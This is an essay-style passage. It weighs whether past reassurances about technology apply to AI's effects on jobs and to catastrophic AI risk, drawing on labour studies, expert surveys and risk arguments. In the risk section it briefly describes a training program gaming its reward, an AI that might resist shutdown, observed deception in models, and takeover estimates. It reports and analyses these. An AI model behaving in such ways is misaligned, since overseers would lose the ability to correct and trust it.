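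An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the experiment's second year, while superforecasters kept expecting too little progress. These were forecasts of test scores, however, and someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how much harm it does.

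## Does the record support today's reassurances about AI and jobs?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite his forecast in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of young workers that has become the most disputed evidence on the subject. Amodei has also warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

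Amodei has a financial interest, since a company whose product could do half of those jobs would be worth a great deal. In most of the earlier disputes, the companies were the ones denying harm.

### What the reassurers promise

In *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, Wharton management professor Peter Cappelli (2026) compares today's fears about AI to earlier scares that came to nothing, from the household robots at the 1964 World's Fair to the prediction that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019. He expects AI to spread slowly because companies have to configure it, maintain it and pay people to check its work. He cites research on public companies that had introduced AI, in which three-quarters got little benefit and only 5% used it systematically. He also points out that most jobs are bundles of tasks, so a school would still need a principal even if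 AI wrote the reports that take up 20% of the principal's time.

That works for a school, which has only one principal. A company with many people doing the same work can hire fewer of them. Cappelli says programmers spend up to 70% of their time on things other than programming. If AI did all the programming, a company with 100 programmers could get the same work done with 70.

Cappelli's list of scares is also weaker evidence than it looks. The household robots and driverless trucks put no one out of work because they weren't good enough. That is evidence that vendors exaggerate, but it doesn't show what happens to workers when a machine performs as promised. His claim is mostly about the technology, as the MIT task force's was in 2020, and the task force's claim soon proved wrong for written work.

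The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes the bolder claim that no technology has ever spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for a long time. It relies on the economist Robert Gordon, who found that since 1300 output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year. If new machines cannot raise output faster than that, they probably cannot destroy jobs much faster either. But this pattern may not continue, and the history includes at least one likely case of lasting mass unemployment, among Britain's hand spinners.

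The Economist accepts that this time could be different and lists the signs to watch for: output per person growing faster than 2.5% a year, a jump in profits, weak wages, and heavy job losses in many industries. It expects any disruption to become visible in a recession, when companies have to cut costs to survive. The recession would make the cause of the disruption hard to identify, as it was in 1975.

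The labour-market economist Guy Berger offers the most testable reassurance. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. American unemployment averaged nearly 9% in those five years. So if AI pushed it to 10% for three years, Amodei's warning and Berger's reassurance would both have come true. Berger also expects many of the affected workers to face falling wages and costly job changes.

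### Acemoglu's small numbers

Daron Acemoglu, whose research on automation and wages appeared earlier, fits neither camp. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity, meaning the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.55% over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He thinks firms will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. Estimates of this kind come from a simple product:

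Productivity gain ≈ share of tasks automated × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.55% gain from automating 5% of tasks implies an average saving of about 11% on those tasks (0.55 ÷ 5). If firms instead automated 20% of tasks and saved 30%, the gain would be 6%, about eleven times as large. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the share of tasks automated and the average saving, both of which better AI would raise. Acemoglu accepts this, and says that huge gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can), which he doubts is near.

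In Acemoglu's model, automation that saves firms little is the worst kind for workers, so people who take his 0.55% figure as good news for workers are mistaken. He told Lichtenberg that people should be talking about AI's "displacement and unequalizing roles".

In July 2026 he also backed a public call for urgent preparation. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when Stanford Digital Economy Lab published *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. One of its organisers, Anton Korinek, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt but AI "may give us only a few years". Korinek was then on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.

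### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the August 2026 edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

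They found that employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed young workers had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110 of them for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89 ÷ 110), up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

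Young workers lost ground mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do their tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

An 11% fall over 43 months would become about 15% over five years at the same rate, far below Amodei's figure of half. The comparison is rough, because young workers in exposed occupations are not quite the same group as entry-level white-collar workers, and the decline could speed up.

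Even a gap of 19% would barely affect national employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and just over half of them were in the exposed occupations, so the gap amounts to about 1% of the total. The reassuring figures and the worrying ones can therefore both be right. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the layoffs are only delayed and expects another year of little hiring or firing.

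### Why similar data give different answers

Critics of the ADP study have blamed higher interest rates, over-hiring by technology companies and remote work, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. Leaving out technology firms made little difference. They also estimated how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, after allowing for various other features of each occupation:

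| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Education explains at least half of it. None of the estimates in the last two rows is statistically significant at the 5% level.

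It isn't clear which row to believe. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so if something other than AI has hurt graduates, we should adjust for education. But if AI hurts graduates because it does the work they trained for, adjusting for education removes part of the effect we want to measure. The researchers found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which supports AI as the explanation. But some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is bigger at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms, than in national surveys.

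Researchers also disagree because they measure different things. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that their unemployment rate could be the highest in years. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

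This is good evidence against a sudden crisis, but it doesn't contradict the ADP study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is missing from the exposed occupations without being unemployed. The household survey also includes far fewer young workers than ADP's records, so it can easily miss a moderate change.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from a regional Federal Reserve bank, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs and not because more are losing their old ones. The Dallas Fed agreed that layoffs were not the cause, but found that the main change was fewer young people entering exposed occupations directly from outside the workforce, and that unemployed people's chances of finding work explained little. New graduates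 who have never had a job have no previous occupation, so a study of unemployed people in exposed occupations is likely to overlook the people the Dallas economists had in mind.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) asked how much AI could have contributed to the general difficulty of finding work. They divided the unemployed by work history and by how exposed their occupations were to AI. After July 2023, the chances of leaving unemployment fell most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations. But this group was small and accounted for at most about a third of the overall decline. Less exposed workers accounted for about half, and AI can hardly have directly caused their difficulties.

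*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, is more alarming. It reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. That gap of about 4.5% built up over roughly seven years, so it would disappear if white-collar growth would have slowed by two-thirds of a percentage point a year anyway. The study also reports, without relying on a trend, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

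Studies of the whole labour market find less effect. Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab still saw no clear effect on employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But if firms keep their 40-year-old programmers and stop hiring 23-year-old ones, the mix of occupations changes very little.

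The evidence on pay is even less settled. Base pay in the ADP records has not adjusted the way employment has. By contrast, in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations where people use AI heavily. Their estimate for service workers is a 24.3% decline, which seems too large for AI alone to have caused so soon. At least one of the two studies is probably picking up effects of something other than AI.

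### Do the old conditions still hold?

Earlier machines didn't reduce total employment, partly because firms adopted them slowly. Language models reached the market in less than half the 14 years that the 1966 Commission had allowed. Individuals have taken them up quickly too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of Americans were using them at work by mid-2025. Companies have been slower to reorganise around them, as Cappelli's figures show. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), 17% fewer firms adopted AI for the first time in September 2026 than in July. So adoption is still fairly slow among companies, where it matters most for jobs. However, Cappelli thinks the biggest cost is setting up and maintaining the tools, and AI that writes software can increasingly do some of that work.

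Earlier machines also replaced only some human abilities. A power loom could weave and a cash machine could count out money, but neither could do much else, so displaced workers could move to jobs that needed other skills. A bookkeeper who retrains as a programmer or translator today will still be competing with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two results. On one test of software engineering, AI went from solving 4.4% of the problems in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. In another comparison, AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Both results are already out of date, and by late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nursing, plumbing and looking after small children are much safer for now, since they need hands as well as judgement. But the condition that Leontief's horses could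 not meet, having other work to move to, has weakened more than any other.

New work appeared after every earlier wave of automation, and some will surely appear this time. But people must also do the new work better or more cheaply than the machines. Acemoglu hopes for AI that lets people offer things they couldn't offer before, as podcasts did when they expanded the demand for news. The ADP study has a little evidence of this. Employment of people over 40 has tended to grow where people mainly use AI to help with their work. We cannot yet tell whether this growth will last or is a stage on the way to automation.

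Governments can do more about demand than about the other conditions. By the Commission's 1966 accounting, for unemployment to rise from 4.2% to 10% in five years, output growth would have to fall roughly 1.2 points a year short of the rate needed to keep everyone at work. For unemployment to reach 20%, the shortfall would have to be about 3.2 points a year. In the 1950s, a rise in unemployment of only 0.4 points a year was enough to start the automation scare.

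Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has warned that raising spending, the usual remedy for unemployment, may not work well this time. According to Market Realist, she said that AI could raise unemployment even as productivity grows, and that the Fed might not be able to respond without risking more inflation. Killingsworth made a similar argument in 1963. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The Commission proposed something similar, and the largest programme that followed lasted only about a decade.

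### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in every group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030. Yet the median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. The median forecast for labour force participation was only a slight fall, about as much as population ageing would explain. Allowing for population growth, 2.5% is about 2% per person, still below The Economist's ceiling.

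The economists were more worried than their median forecasts suggest. In the survey, they gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They predicted that this could bring much faster growth, much more unequal wealth and a large fall in labor force participation. They thought retraining would reverse about one percentage point of that fall, or roughly 2.8 million people. Since both specialists and superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress before, 14% may be too low.

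Smaller surveys are just as divided. When The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.2 million more jobs in 2034 than in 2024, an increase of about 3%. It has usually projected total employment well, but it has no better way than anyone else to account for a technology that did not exist when the trends it uses began.

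Economic models don't settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a 2025 working paper, describes an economy that could end up in different states. In one, productivity more than triples but employment eventually falls by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years, roughly in line with Amodei's warning. In another, AI improves without limit and few jobs disappear.

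### Jobs, pay and people starting out

The record fairly strongly supports the reassurance about total employment, at least until about 2030. None of the past claims that machines would leave enough work for everyone failed outright, and three of them held for a decade or more. Companies are still reorganising slowly, and the United States has more jobs now than when ChatGPT was released four years ago. An ordinary recession could push unemployment above 8%, with or without AI.

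The same reassurance is much weaker for the 2030s. Past workers could always move to work that machines did badly, and no machine in the record could do most of what people can. If AI gets that far, two centuries of experience with looms, computers and robots will be of little use for predicting what happens to jobs, though it will remain a good guide if AI stalls first.

Past reassurances about wages did not hold up as well as those about employment. American employment grew for decades after 1980 while men without a high school diploma became poorer, and a 1987 National Academies panel was only partly right that earnings would keep rising with productivity. Today's studies have produced contradictory findings about pay, so steady employment is not a reliable sign that wages are safe, and Berger is careful not to treat it as one.

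The record gives the least support to reassurances about particular groups. The reassurance that AI will not hurt people entering exposed occupations is already doubtful, but it is too early to say that it has failed, because the ADP gap shrinks so much when researchers allow for education. If AI is the cause, it is hurting newcomers more than experienced workers. Dauth and colleagues found a similar pattern with robots in German factories, whereas the reverse happened with telephone operators.

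Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have done well for four years, but that may not last. Bank tellers did well for thirty years before a third of their jobs disappeared.

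## What does the record say about dismissals of catastrophic AI risk?

Some people who warn about AI worry less about jobs than about catastrophic AI risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of those who dismiss this risk argue that fears about earlier technologies proved wrong, so fears about AI are probably wrong too.

The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in June 2023, in an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had "sparked a moral panic". As evidence, he cited Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past fears about technology. But he conceded that many technologies had done harm, and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

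Andreessen's main argument against the risk of extinction doesn't depend on history. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, with no more goals of its own than a toaster. Two other sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give an example that counts against this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A program being trained to play a boat-racing game learned to score points by circling and hitting the same targets indefinitely, without finishing the race. The program wasn't alive, but it pursued something its makers had not intended.

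Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a better argument from history. He argued that technological breakthroughs have always led people to develop countermeasures, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. He expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as filters block spam. Countermeasures explain why many past fears came to nothing. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, for example, because programmers had spent years correcting the dates in old software. A warning that people acted on can therefore look like a false alarm afterwards.

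### Coffee and chain reactions

In 2024, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticized the simplest argument from past false alarms, that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. One needless panic shows only that needless panics happen, which was already well known.

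A longer list of panics doesn't help much, because anyone can make an opposite list of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander argued that the sceptics would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. How they found their examples also matters. Someone who goes looking for a false alarm will always find one, so an example found that way tells us almost nothing, while one chosen at random would tell us slightly more.

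The opposite argument is that experts wrongly dismissed earlier dangers, so the experts who dismiss AI risk are probably wrong too. Alexander realised he had once liked an argument of this kind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story can refute someone who is completely certain that dangerous AI is impossible, but few people are. Experts have also correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

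The same objection applies to *The doomers were right*, a 2025 blog post by algon33 arguing that past prophets of doom were often correct. It also applies to the six failed reassurances in the previous scorecard, since nobody chose those cases at random. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that several people in AI safety, when asked, knew of no collection of past predictions of technological doom. Without one, neither side can say how often such predictions come true.

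### Is AI like a loom or a bomb?

Even a good count of how often past reassurances held up would be useful only if the earlier technologies resembled AI in the ways that matter. The harms from automation and social media built up over years, so people could measure them and respond. They also left most of society able to help those who were hurt. These technologies could not try to stop anyone from switching them off, but people who fear loss of control think a very capable AI might, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off.

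Whether people would have time to respond is also in dispute between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Koçak and colleagues found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy says they couldn't. The past countermeasures LeCun cites can't settle this, because in every case people survived long enough to develop them.

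For catastrophic AI risk, weapons are a closer comparison than looms. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), nearly every Western thinker after the First World War suddenly worried that more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of people and ended with two atomic bombs, so it would be odd to call that fear a false alarm. The forum post about the missing dataset criticises sceptics for tending to leave nuclear weapons off their lists.

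Physicists have at least twice judged correctly that a particular machine would not end the world. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions throughout the Earth's history.

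These are the most encouraging precedents for anyone who dismisses AI risk, but two cases are too few for a base rate. Both also relied on physics that other experts could check, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Even physicists can leave something out, as they did in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

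### Why survivors never find an extinction

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another forum post, repeats the common point that the base rate for human extinction is zero. This is true, but anyone alive to calculate that rate would get zero, however much danger people had been in.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each invented the same dangerous machine, and it had a 1% chance of killing everyone on a planet, about 990 planets would survive. If the chance were 90%, about 100 would. Historians on the surviving planets would find no extinctions in either case, so they couldn't tell from that record how lucky they had been. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive at all is some evidence for the lower risk.

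If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of such predictions will therefore contain only false alarms and unresolved cases, even if some of the warnings described a serious danger.

Survivors can still learn from disasters that kill only some people. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have killed a tenth of humanity in one disaster, and none has. That is fair evidence that most technologies don't come close to killing everyone. Our species has also survived about 300,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests that the risk of extinction from natural causes is small in any one century but is very little evidence about the danger of a machine that nobody has built before.

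The collider physicists avoided the problem by pointing out that cosmic rays also hit very dense stars, which would trap any dangerous black hole. If the collisions were dangerous, many of those stars would be gone, and astronomers would still be alive to observe their absence.

### How much a dismissal should count

A dismissal can be evidence even if the history behind it is weak. Its value depends on how often experts dismiss dangers that turn out to be real compared with those that don't.

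Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies cause a catastrophe, and that experts dismiss the danger of 60 of those 100 (60%) and of 810 of the 900 harmless ones (90%). Of the 870 technologies whose danger they dismiss, 60 cause a catastrophe, or about 7%. A dismissal should therefore lower the estimated risk from 10% to about 7%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

Odds of harm after the dismissal = odds before × likelihood ratio

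The odds begin at 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 90%, or about 0.67, so the new odds are 0.67 to 9, which is again about 7%. All the numbers are invented, and changing them can change the answer a great deal:

| Risk before | Chance of a dismissal if harmful | Chance of a dismissal if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 9.5% |
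| 10% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

A dismissal is no evidence about a danger when the speaker would have made it whether or not the danger was real, as in the third row. A company defending its product may be close to this case. The fourth row is more like the collider case, where physicists could check the danger properly and would seldom have dismissed a real one.

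Repeated dismissals add less evidence than they seem to. If ten experts reached the same view independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.67, the risk would fall from 10% to about 0.2%. But if all ten had read the same essay about moral panics, their agreement would be little more evidence than one expert's view.

In the first row, experts decline to dismiss the risks of 130 technologies, and 40 of those (about 31%) are harmful. When experts normally offer reassurance, their declining to do so is much more informative than another reassurance would be.

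The scorecard can't supply the real percentages. It lists reassurances that people gave, so it leaves out every technology about which experts gave none.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject this exercise. They argue that AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model, so any starting figure, such as 10%, is only a personal judgement. This objection applies as much to Andreessen's argument as to the arguments he criticises.

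"AI as Normal Technology" argues from history that powerful technologies spread slowly. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to reorganise around it. The paper predicts that AI will take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. It argues that an AI would have to prove reliable at less important decisions before an organisation let it make important ones. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

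Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could tell us whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They do not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because no amount of measurement would reveal whether it will happen.

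This is a much stronger case than the argument from panics, because it describes what would keep people safe, which lets us examine how those protections might fail. Testing an AI on small tasks works only if it behaves the same way on big ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect deception.

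They also think the risks come mainly from putting AI to use, not from developing it. But companies can use a powerful model themselves without releasing it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to reserve for internal use more of the AI systems that are best at programming and research. AI that helps design its successors inside a laboratory could become very capable before hospitals, banks or regulators had tested it.

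Other critics dispute the historical comparison. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to giving "speculative" risks a lower priority. The asteroid example supports the group on this point, because astronomers hurried to measure YR4's path when the chance of impact was 2%. But they had years before it could arrive, while with AI the decisive measurement may require building the dangerous system first.

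Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance also has conditions. It leaves out military AI, where commanders may be under the most pressure to use a system before testing it fully. For everything else, it relies on resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. The reassurance therefore depends on how those in charge act, as it did with the active badge, which was worth wearing only if the people in control respected privacy.

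### Do experts agree that the risk is small?

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 answered one question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

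Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take the survey, which had invited about 20,000 people. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. Only about 14% of those invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, which shows how much the result can depend on who answers.

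Researchers' answers to an open question give a very different impression. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them. Most of the answers concerned problems such as misinformation, job losses and surveillance. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily mention misinformation first, since it is already happening.

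Prominent researchers disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, Bengio's at 20% and LeCun's at less than 0.01%. Some of the differences come from definitions. It also lists Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, at 46%. That figure covers any way people might permanently ruin their future soon after building powerful AI, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

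More recent evidence shows no movement towards a reassuring consensus. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, though those at universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at leading companies. This sample is not representative either, since 182 people were invited and some of those who agreed came through an AI safety programme. On the Fridman podcast, guests' conclusions about extinction were pessimistic 106 times, optimistic 87 times and neutral 16 times.

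*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 survey question. Their answers add almost no evidence, because models learn from what people have written, including the survey.

None of this shows that the risk is high, and a median of 5% means that the typical respondent expects people to keep control. But these experts agree far less than the economists who voted almost unanimously in 2014 on automation's past effect on jobs. It is wrong to tell the public that experts have looked into AI catastrophe and found nothing to worry about.

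### Different people are worried this time

In the automation debate, the people who worked most closely with the machines were often the least worried. Henry Ford claimed that machines created 100 jobs for every one they eliminated, according to Pessimists Archive, and President Eisenhower said in 1955 that fears about automation had always proved groundless. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, expected no economic upheaval. The best-known warning came from a committee that included few economists.

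The fear of losing control of machines also dates back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. But the National Commission studied jobs and incomes, so its success in predicting employment is not evidence for or against Good's idea.

Many warnings now come from the people who build the technology. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated the chance of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

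Andreessen complained that such warnings are impossible to test, and he is partly right. If humanity is still alive in ten years, that will be very weak evidence against Hubinger's view, because he may have put the chance of survival at almost 90%. Williams's warning is easier to test, unless governments act.

Companies may also gain from sounding frightened. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, call the fear of AI an unusual moral panic because the heads of AI companies and their investors are spreading it. Investors pay for powerful products, and a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful. Andreessen similarly suspected that some people who warn about AI want regulations that would keep out competitors. He invests in AI companies, so he would lose money if governments restricted them.

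Self-interest is a good reason to give little weight to a chief executive's estimate, but it explains much less about the views of Bengio, a university professor, or of company researchers who call for limits on their own employers.

However, building neural networks doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge. They cite Hinton's remark that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed". The engineers' alarm is a reason to examine their arguments, but it doesn't show that their probability estimates are right.

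### When nobody can undo the mistake

The same chance of disaster can justify different decisions about different technologies. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would always prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 5% chance of happening. If people could notice the disaster early and repair it for $10 billion, the expected loss without the precaution would be $0.5 billion (5% × $10 billion), so waiting would be cheaper. If the damage were permanent and cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be $5 billion, and the precaution would be worth buying.

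The precaution against the permanent disaster is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2%, so the dismissal that lowered the risk from 10% to 7% wouldn't change the decision. A dismissal could lower the risk from 10% to below 2% only if it were more than five times as likely when the danger is false as when it is real, and few bare statements of opinion are that informative.

Real decisions are harder because human extinction has no sensible price, and people disagree about how much to count generations who would never be born. The precaution may also fail, and delay does harm of its own, some of it permanent. If AI would have helped to cure a disease, a pause could lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have been saved.

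Narayanan and Kapoor oppose making policy from calculations like these. They think the probabilities have no proper foundation, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief others can reasonably reject. They also warn that some precautions could increase the danger. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI, for example, concentrates control over the technology and means that a single theft or fault could affect everyone who relies on those companies.

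The possibility of permanent harm is therefore a stronger argument for reversible precautions than for irreversible ones. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976, as one adviser suggested, would have been reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor support similar steps for AI, including early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and whistleblower protection. Someone who agrees with Hinton about the risk could support all of these, but would probably not think they were enough.

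*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires all the relevant companies and governments to halt the race together. Governments could lift the halt if research showed the danger was small, but they might keep the powers they had acquired to enforce it.
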